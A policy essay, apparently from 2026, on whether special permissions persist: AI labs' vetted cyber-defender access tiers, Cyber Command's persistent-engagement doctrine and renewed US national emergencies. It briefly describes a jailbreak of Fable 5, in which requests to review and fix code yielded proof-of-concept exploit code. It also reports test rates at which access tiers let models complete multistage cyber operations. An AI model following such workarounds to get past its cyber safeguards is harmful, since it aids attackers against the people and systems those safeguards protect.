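Csernatoni and Pawlak published their paper three days before the intrusion began. They argue that AI agents change the structure of the threat because they can operate continuously and in large numbers, while existing defenses assume identifiable human attackers who proceed one step at a time. ChinaTalk quotes a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, who says that a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail 10,000 times and still succeed on the next attempt.

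The July incident was one of several that summer. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. But by late September, Martin adds, nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite a British government test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated intrusion but struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. If most attacks fail, defenders can face them constantly without being in a permanent emergency.

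For a single company, the crises may remain far apart. If Hugging Face had an intrusion like July's every three months, it would spend about 20 days a year in crisis and could keep its usual limits on the other 345. But it would be hard to know when each crisis began. Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the intruder probably had the whole weekend before anyone recognized an emergency. A defensive agent that could isolate machines only after someone declared an emergency would have been unable to do so for most of the attack. This is a strong reason to allow quick, reversible isolation under the ordinary rules and to reserve emergency permission for actions that are harder to undo.

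## Special access for cyber defenders: from urgent measure to standing program

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their models' limits on cyber work for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access program after the intrusion. Anthropic's exemption began in April 2026 as an urgent measure for about 50 organizations. Six months later, it was a standing program that security teams of almost any size could apply to join.

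### How Anthropic's exemption grew

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7 because Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it expected similar models to spread soon. Besides the launch partners, more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic's launch announcement called the project an "urgent attempt" to use the model for defense, but also the start of a longer-term effort that would continue for many months. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and set prices for usage after the $100 million in free credits ran out. It did not promise an end date, so it broke no promise when it later expanded the exemption.

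Glasswing was never formally temporary, so it is a poor test of whether temporary grants become permanent. It is more useful for examining whether the reasons for granting special access ever lead a company to end it.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. It thought hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" before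 such models became generally available or reached attackers.

Anthropic's reasoning implies that the exemption should continue after that window closes, because more defenders will need access once attackers have comparable models. At least one partner expected the change to last. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, as saying at the launch that AI had crossed a threshold and "there is no going back".

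The exemption could still become unnecessary. Anthropic's eventual goal was to release models like Mythos to everyone, once its safeguards could block the most dangerous uses. Fable 5 was a first step. It gave the public a model of this class but blocked dual-use cyber work, which can help attackers as well as defenders. In August, Anthropic also began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns only its findings and suggested patches. A person must approve each patch. A company that needs only patches can therefore get them without access to a model that would write attack code on request.

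For other work, Anthropic made the exemption more durable. On October 6 it merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which covers its current models and "new models moving forward". Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2. A new model's release would be a natural time to reconsider whether defenders still need special access, but the program now covers new models by default. Former Glasswing members didn't need new approval for the models they already used, though that wording would let Anthropic review their access to later ones.

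Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allows the company to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" of access, but it sets no expiry date for grants. Until December 15, the access keys that members of the lowest tier use to connect their software to the models expire every seven days, so a stolen key stops working within a week. The member's permission continues until someone decides to end it. By contrast, a grid security emergency order lapses after 15 days unless officials justify another one.

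### What each tier unlocks

Anyone can use Anthropic's public models to review code, look for flaws in their own software and sort security alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes three tiers that permit progressively riskier work. Anthropic tested the safeguards by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, each requiring a multistage cyber operation. It ran each challenge five times at each of three levels of access, for 50 trials per level.

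| Access | Work it permits | Who can apply | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary code review and alert sorting | No application needed | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Security teams, infrastructure operators, software maintainers, some individual researchers | 46 | 4 |
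| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorized break-in tests and simulated attacks | Organizations that test their own or clients' security | 0 | 34 |

The top tier, Specialized Access, is for a small group of organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids, flight software and bank transfer networks. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a 67.6% success rate for the model without any safeguards, which represents this tier. The model achieved 68% under Red Team Access, so the safeguards remaining in that tier did not lower its success rate on these challenges. Those safeguards still block a few actions, such as deploying ransomware.

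The test measures how far each tier lets a user carry out an attack, but not how often Defense Access interrupts a legitimate investigation, which was Hugging Face's problem. A tier meant for reading malware should block most attempts to run a complete operation, so the 46 blocks are reassuring if the same safeguards let an incident responder work without interruption.

The four successes matter more, because if every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone misusing Defense Access would be more likely than not to complete an operation within nine attempts. The real odds could be lower, since the successes may all have come from one easy challenge. A member who triggers repeated blocks should also attract attention, because Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for misuse. At the Red Team level, where nothing was blocked in the test, those records and the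 original vetting provide most of the protection.

Vetting also makes it hard to grant access only when a crisis starts. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, and a Red Team review may take a few weeks. If the program had existed in July and Hugging Face had applied on the first day of the intrusion, it might have waited until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended. Companies therefore need approval in advance, even if they rarely use it. An organization's administrators decide which employees receive access, so a grid company could stay approved and assign access only during an incident. This would let it restore access faster without leaving employees with the extra capabilities between crises.

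### OpenAI's parallel program

OpenAI had started earlier, launching a pilot in February 2026 after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions to their security work, and a few organizations could get more permissive models by invitation. In April, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyze a program without its source code. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, published by CNN, reports that OpenAI opened access later that month to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices.

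In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and the higher Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2% for Blue members. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still makes it refuse nearly all such requests. Red members could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, which completed 95%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

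Days before OpenAI gave cyber defenders a less restricted model, it delayed the release of its next model, Astra, because safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A developer can relax the limits on one model while holding back a stronger one. But the relaxed limits tend to extend to more capable models over time, as models once considered too dangerous to release become available to vetted defenders.

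GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, at first for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) describes stricter identity and account requirements, more frequent checks when a user requests high-risk actions, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. OpenAI also trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion so that it would stay within the systems it had permission to test. The company extended its exemption to a stronger model and added controls at the same time, so the options for such a grant go beyond keeping it or rolling it back.

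Later that month, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI. NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with the company's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). To Russia or China, this access would look less clearly defensive than a hospital's permission to analyze malware, so it is more likely to worsen the security dilemma that Jervis described. Under its rules, Anthropic takes a more cautious approach to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

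### Whether the companies were answering each other

The timing of the announcements suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing. Two days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was planning its own cybersecurity product. OpenAI announced its wider program on April 14. Anthropic added its 150 organizations on June 2, and on June 22 OpenAI announced a partner program that let vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers. OpenAI introduced the Daybreak tiers on August 10. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced similar work with security companies and said it would expand its own verification program.

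The companies also criticized each other's approach, at least indirectly. A week after Anthropic chose its first partners, the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told Gold that the company didn't want to reserve these tools for the largest corporations.

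But OpenAI's pilot can't have been a response to Glasswing, because it came two months earlier. Training GPT-5.4-Cyber and preparing to admit thousands of users probably also took longer than a week. Both companies faced the same pressures, including new models with stronger hacking skills, defenders who complained about refusals, and the prospect of attackers with similar tools. Those pressures could have produced much the same sequence even if neither company had watched the other.

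Competition may well have affected the timing and presentation of the expansions, but there is little evidence that it was the main reason for them. The companies' stated reasons don't settle the question. OpenAI's August announcement mentions attackers who will use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, and does not mention Anthropic's program. Anthropic's June announcement does refer to other AI companies, but out of concern that they will release dangerous models without safeguards, not that they will win over its customers.

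OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted access despite competing with each other. AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) notes that on April 30, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders", although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticized Anthropic for restricting Mythos in the same way. Anthropic began with a short list of partners and later accepted applications from individuals. The two programs have come to look alike, with easier access for defensive work and closer vetting for attack work.

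A better test of the rollback penalty would be one company closing its program while the other kept its own open. If defenders moved to the rival and the first company reopened its program to win them back, competition would clearly have reversed the rollback. The closest cases so far are two smaller withdrawals in the summer of 2026.

### The suspension in June

The US export-control directive of June 12 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. It applied to all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. The company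 replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that concern about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy also influenced the decision. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, small programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams use these programs to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can also build on them. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

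Defenders lost both models for 19 days, until July 1. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's program also continued. The loss was therefore probably smaller for large organizations with several suppliers than for a team that had built its work around Fable 5. In mid-June, Axios reported fears that American defenses would suffer, but it didn't report any successful attack that the missing models would have prevented.

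Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. Researchers also told Axios that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools. This is the rollback penalty argument, except that here the government chose the restriction and private defenders bore the consequences.

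The models returned two weeks after the letter, but that doesn't prove the letter, or fear of losing ground to China, changed anyone's mind. The government might have accepted Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, or Anthropic might have offered new controls. Some of the stated reasons for the suspension are known, but it's unclear why it ended. Anthropic's August announcement presents Mythos 5 as back in use without explaining the reversal.

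The suspension also removed Fable 5 from ordinary customers, because Anthropic had no quick way to apply an order about nationality to only some users. It therefore wasn't a deliberate rollback of special access for defenders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If a program already verifies its members, it might be able to exclude particular users under a future government order without cutting off everyone else.

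### The revocations in August

OpenAI revoked several researchers' access in August 2026, but its reasons are unclear. The company's long announcement about Daybreak that month lists its access controls, including identity checks, monitoring and restrictions on approved use, but does not mention the revocations. OpenAI also required hardware security keys for individual accounts from September 1. It is unclear what defensive work the researchers had to stop, or whether OpenAI later restored their access, so there is no basis for saying that competition or lost defensive work led it to reverse the revocations.

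Removing several people from a program with thousands of members loses OpenAI little business and leaves most defenders unaffected. A company could remove members every month while the exemption grew to cover more people overall. Such revocations limit misuse, but they are little evidence of whether the company could accept the consequences of withdrawing the exemption from everyone.

### When the risk has fallen far enough

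On October 8, two days after introducing its three tiers, Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which it called a long-term commitment. The mission provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to critical infrastructure operators, and free security scans to open-source projects. Anthropic said Glasswing partners had found many flaws but acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". If the exemption depends on that risk, whether it continues will depend on how much reduction counts as sufficient.

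The number of flaws found is the easiest figure to publish but one of the least useful for this purpose. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. That total rises when more people search, models improve, or software is worse than anyone thought. A falling total would be just as ambiguous, because partners might have fixed the flaws or stopped looking.

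The number of flaws fixed is closer to what matters than the number found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard counted 37,966 findings. Garrity identified 5,276 of them as confirmed, distinct flaws in the public ledger, of which only 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger but marked only 15 more as fixed. At that rate, maintainers would take decades to fix the 4,866 flaws they had received but not yet fixed.

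But the ledger misses many fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws in April alone, more than the ledger records in total. Partners also repair their own systems without announcing it. Garrity's figures are good evidence of a serious backlog in open-source software, but they don't measure how much safer Glasswing has made its partners.

Reports of flaws take work to check, which is a problem for the case for wider access. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analyzed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic says it lacks enough people to check its findings. If checking and repair are what hold defenders back, giving more people a model that finds flaws could lengthen the queue of reports. Access that helps defenders confirm flaws and write patches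 would do more to shorten it, as would the Cyber Mission's on-site engineers.

A fix protects nobody until someone installs it. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that installing fixes is especially difficult for critical infrastructure providers. The number of months a utility stays exposed after attackers catch up with each new model would be a more useful measure for it than the number of fixes.

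Harm from actual attacks would be the most direct measure. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), Anthropic tries to estimate how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth of intrusion. A sustained fall in that advantage would be encouraging. But Anthropic can observe misuse of its own models much more easily than attacks that use an open-weight model on private hardware, so a drop in the misuse it records might only mean that attackers had changed tools.

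None of these measures shows whether defenders still need the exemption. Risk could remain high while special access added almost nothing, perhaps because public models had become good enough for ordinary defensive work. Risk could also fall because of the access and rise again without it. A drill could distinguish these cases by having two equally skilled teams investigate the same simulated intrusion, one with a public model and the other with Defense Access. If the team with the public model took six hours and the other took five, the exemption would be helping little with that kind of work, and Anthropic could end that part of it with little loss. If the team with the public model took 60 hours, there would be a good reason to keep it.

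Anthropic could repeat the drill whenever it releases a model and renew each tier only where the difference was large. But Anthropic sells access to these models, so it has a financial interest in the result. When it announced Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could run the drills and publish how much slower each team was without the exemption.

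## US Cyber Command's doctrine that the threat never pauses

Anthropic and OpenAI extended their exemptions one model at a time, but US Cyber Command, which defends American military networks and carries out cyber operations against adversaries, has a general argument for permanent authority. Since 2018, its policy has been that hostile states are always active in American networks, so its forces must always be active against them, under authority that does not depend on a crisis. Human commanders hold that authority, not AI, but the government has used it for eight years under three administrations, long enough to see whether anyone narrowed it and what happened next.

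### From approving each operation to delegating authority

Under Presidential Policy Directive 20, an Obama-era order, the military usually had to coordinate extensively with other agencies, and often needed a decision by the president, before it could disrupt something in a foreign network (Healey and Caudill, *Success of Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, 2020). Critics thought the process caused needless delay, while supporters valued it because it made officials consider an operation's possible repercussions (WorkScoop, *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*). John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, found the process "frozen solid" (CyberScoop, *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon to carry out cyber operations*).

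In August 2018, President Trump replaced Presidential Policy Directive 20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Its text is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Cyber Command had become equal in rank to the military's other combatant commands in May 2018, and Borghard and Lonergan of the Army Cyber Institute wrote that its commander was meant to have authority to act comparable to that of the other commanders. That reason for delegating authority would apply even if attacks were rare, so belief in a constant threat was not the only cause.

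NSPM-13 resembles the ordinary rule a government might write once it accepts that a threat is persistent. It was not an emergency grant, because it did not respond to a particular crisis. But the government did not defend this rule openly. Congress waited more than 17 months for the documents it needed to oversee the operations, according to Potomac Officers Club's *White House Releases Document Governing US Cyber Ops Policy*. After reading them, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

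### The case for operating without a break

Cyber Command calls its policy *persistent engagement*. Emily Goldman led the team that wrote the command's 2018 vision, according to the biography in Goldman's *Persistent Engagement and the Private Sector*. Goldman, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett gave the fullest version of the theory in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. The Lowy Institute's *Binary error* describes the book as an attempt at a new paradigm for cybersecurity.

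The theory starts from the fact that computer networks are connected. Rival cyber forces are therefore in contact all the time, whether or not the target notices, unlike armies, which can stay on their own sides of a border.

Constant contact lets a state gain a lot through operations that are each too small to justify a war. Suppose a country would retaliate with force only against an attack that did at least 20 units of damage. A rival could carry out 30 intrusions a year, each doing one unit of damage, without provoking that response. If the victim treated each intrusion as a minor incident, it would lose 30 units over the year, more than in the 20-unit attack it was prepared to deter.

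Deterrence is a poor answer to a threat that never pauses, because it aims to prevent contact that is already happening. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that deterrence may still work against the most destructive cyberattacks. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, argues that nuclear security depends on nobody acting and conventional security on episodic action in crises and wars, while the cyber environment rewards states for acting continuously.

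A state should therefore keep disrupting its rivals' operations close to where they start, which Cyber Command calls "defending forward". If it stops between crises, contact with its rivals continues and they take the initiative. This is a strong version of the rollback penalty, since a state would incur it whenever it paused, even if no rival noticed and exploited the pause.

The theory also predicts that constant action will eventually make the contest less intense. Rivals learn which operations the other side will tolerate by acting and seeing how it responds, without negotiating a treaty. In its 2018 vision, Cyber Command expected adversaries to shift resources to defense and reduce their attacks.

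The strongest part of this argument is the first, that contact is constant and small gains add up, which even critics largely accept. But it doesn't follow that a state has to respond by operating in other countries' networks. Healey and Snyder (2026) argue in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* that if cyberspace lacks defensible borders, building fortifications is a more natural response than striking back.

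### Healey's objections

Jason Healey of Columbia University, who helped set up the world's first cyber command in 1998, was an early critic. In *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* (2018), he agreed with Cyber Command's diagnosis but warned that its vision ignored many of the risks. He published the academic version, *The implications of persistent (and permanent) engagement in cyberspace*, in 2019.

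Healey's main objection is that the policy may provoke attacks. As Chin explains in *The Collateral Frictions of “Defending Forward”*, disruption brings stability only if it persuades adversaries to move resources from attack to defense. If attack tools are cheap and easy to repurpose, an adversary can replace what it lost and hit back harder.

Suppose a rival attempts 30 intrusions a year, and constant operations stop a third of them, so 20 succeed. If the operations also anger the rival into attempting 45, a third of those fail and 30 succeed, as many as before. If the rival attempts more than 45, the policy is harmful. In the grid company's case, rolling back a permission could raise the rate of attack, but on Healey's account keeping one could raise it too. A government would have to estimate both effects to know which choice is safer.

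Rivals may also see little point in restraint if the permission to operate against them continues whatever they do. Healey and Caudill doubt that Russian or Chinese leaders could be confident that moderating their cyber operations would end American pressure, since they might still face espionage, sanctions and indictments. Announcing what would end the American operations might help, but American military officers had no direct contact with their Chinese or Russian counterparts at the time.

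The other objection is that the policy has no stated condition for ending. Healey and Snyder quote Healey's 2018 demand that the Pentagon state how long success would take, how anyone would recognize it and what would count as failure. Otherwise the military could always answer that it was "almost there" and needed a little more freedom. No change in the number of attacks would lead to rollback, because the military could take a fall as evidence that the policy is working and should continue, and a rise as evidence that the threat is worse and the policy should expand.

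Cyber Command could have avoided this by setting a test for success in advance. For example, it could have said that the president should reconsider the delegation if severe attacks by foreign states had not fallen by a quarter within five years. Choosing the measure would have been hard, because better detection makes attacks look more common, but officials could at least have argued about it before they knew the result.

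General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command from 2018, denied that it was fighting for the sake of fighting. *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* (Nakasone, 2019) presented persistence as a way to achieve objectives that national leaders set. In 2020, Nakasone and Michael Sulmeyer added that the command assessed the risks of each operation, and that inaction also had risks, including continued Chinese espionage and Russian intimidation. This is a fair reply to critics who would have the command do nothing, but it doesn't establish when the command should scale back its operations.

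War on the Rocks noted that by then Cyber Command was claiming less for the policy than in 2018, when it had expected to influence adversaries' behavior and help set norms. If Cyber Command now aims only to disrupt each operation as it comes, it has given up the one ending its original vision offered, in which adversaries eventually attack less.

### Whether attacks fell

The best-known success came around the 2018 American midterm elections, when Cyber Command disrupted internet access at a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election. According to an article in Lawfare, the risk to the 2018 elections appeared to have fallen, without apparent retaliation. The article left open whether Russia would be deterred or would try harder next time. Stopping one operation for a few days can be worthwhile even without a lasting effect, but it is better evidence for allowing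 such disruption at critical moments than for allowing it constantly.

The worst fears about the policy have not come true either. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) found strong evidence that cyber operations had generally not led to larger, conventional conflicts, though it also examined how that might change. Chatham House found no evidence at the time of writing that persistent engagement had caused significant instability. But a policy can increase cyberattacks without causing a war. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) warned that some adversaries might respond to disruption by taking more risks, such as releasing tools before testing them properly.

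By September 2026, Healey and Snyder saw no obvious reduction in hostile activity. They write that Cyber Command's statements to Congress list dozens of activities but no adversary that backed down. They concede that defenders have made attacks harder and that some successes may be secret. But nobody can tell whether the policy failed or prevented something worse without knowing how many attacks would have happened under the old rules. Their evidence counts heavily against the 2018 prediction that adversaries would reduce their attacks, but much less against the claim that disruption helps.

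From 2013, the Obama administration pressed China at every level of government over the theft of trade secrets, and China later cut such operations drastically, according to American officials and the security company FireEye. This was one of the steepest declines identified, and it came while the military still needed approval for each operation. The episode concerned one country and one kind of theft, but it shows that a persistent threat can shrink without a standing permission to attack, and that diplomacy may reduce a threat when disruption could not.

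### What later administrations did

The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022. A source told CyberScoop that the aim was to regularize a "highly unusual" delegation of cyber authority, according to SC Media's *Trump-era cyber authorities to DOD, Cyber Command under review*. The State Department wanted a greater say because military operations often run through private computers in foreign countries, and the memorandum had largely prevented the department from telling those countries about them. The department also thought the Pentagon gave too little weight to human rights and diplomacy.

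By November 2022 the Pentagon had largely won. Sources told CyberScoop that it had kept key parts of its authority. The revised memorandum, which went to President Biden for review, would require the Pentagon to send the White House its plans well before an operation and would let other agencies object through a formal dispute process. This modestly narrowed the Pentagon's authority by giving civilians more opportunity to intervene, without returning to the old system of approval.

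In December 2025 the second Trump administration was planning another review of NSPM-13, aimed at more aggressive operations. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the administration's thinking who spoke of taking off "the kid gloves". The White House published a new cyber strategy in March 2026. Healey and Snyder quote the Pentagon's top cyber official saying that the country "must dominate the cyber domain".

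At a conference in September 2026, that official, Katie Sutton, still traced the military's position to the authority it gained in 2018, as Otto (2026) reports in *Pentagon cyber chief*. Sutton described cyber operations as an integrated part of warfare, no longer only a tool against hostile hackers, and as an option that leaders could use before resorting to physical force. The authority now has uses beyond the constant contest that first justified it, so the military would have other reasons to keep it even if hostile hacking declined.

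### Did narrowing the authority bring a penalty?

Supporters of the delegation expected one. During the 2022 review, Representative Mike Gallagher urged Biden to leave NSPM-13 as it was, arguing that its speed was an essential deterrent to adversaries like Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine (WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum-13*). Cyber Command's work against Russian operations in Ukraine also helped the Pentagon's case. One source told CyberScoop that the command's "good wins" showed the value of moving faster.

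There is little sign that the changes did any harm. A senior official told CyberScoop that the administration had not changed its ability to use offensive operations, which suggests that the changes were too small to show whether the penalty was real. Sending plans to the White House earlier matters little if an operation takes months to prepare, but much more if the opportunity lasts an hour. The *expectation* of a penalty was enough to prevent a larger rollback, even if the penalty was not real.

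A closer test came in early 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia. A Defense News report, carried in Pub K Group's *Hegseth Halts US Offensive Cyberoperations Against Russia*, described the order as rolling back some efforts against a key adversary while security experts were calling for more. There seems to be no public evidence that Russia attacked more as a result.

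The pause may still have done harm. The order left the CIA and the National Security Agency to continue their own programs, according to KERO's *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia*, so Russia still faced American operations. The order also suspended the use of a permission without revoking it, and Hegseth could presumably have lifted the suspension quickly. An analyst with access to classified records could compare Russian intrusions before, during and after the pause with Chinese ones over the same weeks. If only the Russian intrusions rose, that would be some evidence that the pause did harm, though Russian activity also depends on the war in Ukraine and on diplomacy.

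### From human commanders to AI agents

The theory's account of constant contact applies at least as well to AI attackers, which don't need rest. But a constant threat requires constant work, and people can approve actions around the clock if someone with enough authority is always on duty. The reason to delegate is speed, which is why Ney's description of NSPM-13 refers to time-sensitive operations. Nightly intrusions give the grid company a reason to staff a night shift, but they justify automatic disconnection only if they move faster than that shift can respond.

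Healey's warning about provocation carries over mainly to AI that acts in other people's networks, not to an agent that disconnects its owner's substations.

NSPM-13 differs from delegation to AI mainly in that it moved decisions from one group of people to another. A commander can testify to Congress, lose the job over a bad decision, and notice that an operation that made sense last week would now disrupt peace talks. Joshua Rudd, nominated to lead Cyber Command, told senators in January 2026 that decisions to use offensive cyber tools belong to civilian leaders, according to The Siasat Daily's *US warns cyber war already underway*. Delegating the same decision to an AI agent would remove a person from it, a step that the officials behind NSPM-13 never had to justify.

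A shortage of people has also limited how much the military does with its authority. Sutton said that requests for cyber operations far exceed what the force can carry out, and she wants the Pentagon to become "an AI-first organization". If AI agents did most of the work, the military could run many times as many operations under the same delegation of authority. Mistakes could also multiply, and Sutton warned of poisoned data and weakened guardrails.

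The Army has begun to plan for such teams on the defensive side. By October 2026, one of its task forces had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents, including network analysts and analytic support, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Whether people make every important decision will depend on what the agents may change without approval, not on how many agents there are.

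A better precedent for AI may be the program the White House created in August 2026 to let vetted companies help disrupt foreign cybercriminals. NSPM-13 delegated authority to the military, but the new memorandum requires the government to approve every company operation in writing, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). Companies must post a $1 million bond, and the government reviews their participation at least once a year. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) bars the program's two directors from approving operations that would result in "Critical Outcomes", which Wiley describes as loss of life or an event at the level of an armed attack.

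Cybercrime is as persistent as state hacking, yet the government did not give companies the freedom it gave its commanders. It seems to have cared more about how much it trusted whoever would act than about how long the threat would last. An AI agent has a shorter track record than either companies or commanders. Written approval for each action would be too slow against an attacker that takes over substations in seconds, but a utility could still copy the yearly review and the list of outcomes that its agent may never risk on its own.

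## National emergencies that were renewed, absorbed into law or ended

A yearly review restrains a power only if the reviewers sometimes refuse to extend it. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since 2001 has renewed the one declared after the September 11 attacks. France ended a similar emergency after two years, but first wrote several of its powers into ordinary law. The U.S. Congress has let other powers lapse almost entirely. These cases help show whether a power lasts because the danger continues or only because nobody withdraws it.

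### Twenty-five renewals

President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the September 11 attacks. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* reports that President Trump renewed it in September 2026 because "the terrorist threat continues". Trump gave the same reason in 2025, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks*.

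The reason for renewal is true, but it would be true in almost any year. A more useful question is whether terrorism still requires powers that the government lacks under ordinary law. The president doesn't have to answer that question, and nobody else has to agree that the threat continues. Trump simply told Congress in *House Document 119-88* that he had determined the 2025 renewal to be necessary.

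Most of the powers concern military staffing, judging by the statutes listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations under the National Emergencies Act, Part 1* (2019). They let the president call up reservists and exceed the usual limits on the number of officers. In October 2017, Trump expanded their use to let the Air Force recall retired pilots during a shortage. That shortage would have been a reason to continue the emergency even if terrorism had disappeared.

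The renewals are puzzling under the grid company's rule, because a president can restore a lapsed emergency with a signature. President Biden ended an emergency at the southern border on his first day in office, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back. When a president can restore an emergency that quickly, ending it in a quiet year should carry little risk. But a president who ended this one would be blamed if an attack followed, while the harm from keeping it falls mostly on other people.

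Some measures also fail if they lapse even briefly. A companion order from September 2001 lets the government freeze the property of people it links to terrorism. If the order lapsed for a day, those people could empty their accounts before the government restored it. Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official quoted in Truthout, wrote that nobody had decided to make this system permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". Wood added that the people who created it had not been thinking of Venezuela or fentanyl.

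### An authorization with no expiry date

In September 2001, Congress also authorized the president to use military force against anyone the president determines carried out or aided the September 11 attacks, or sheltered those who did. The authorization has no end date, so no president has had to renew it.

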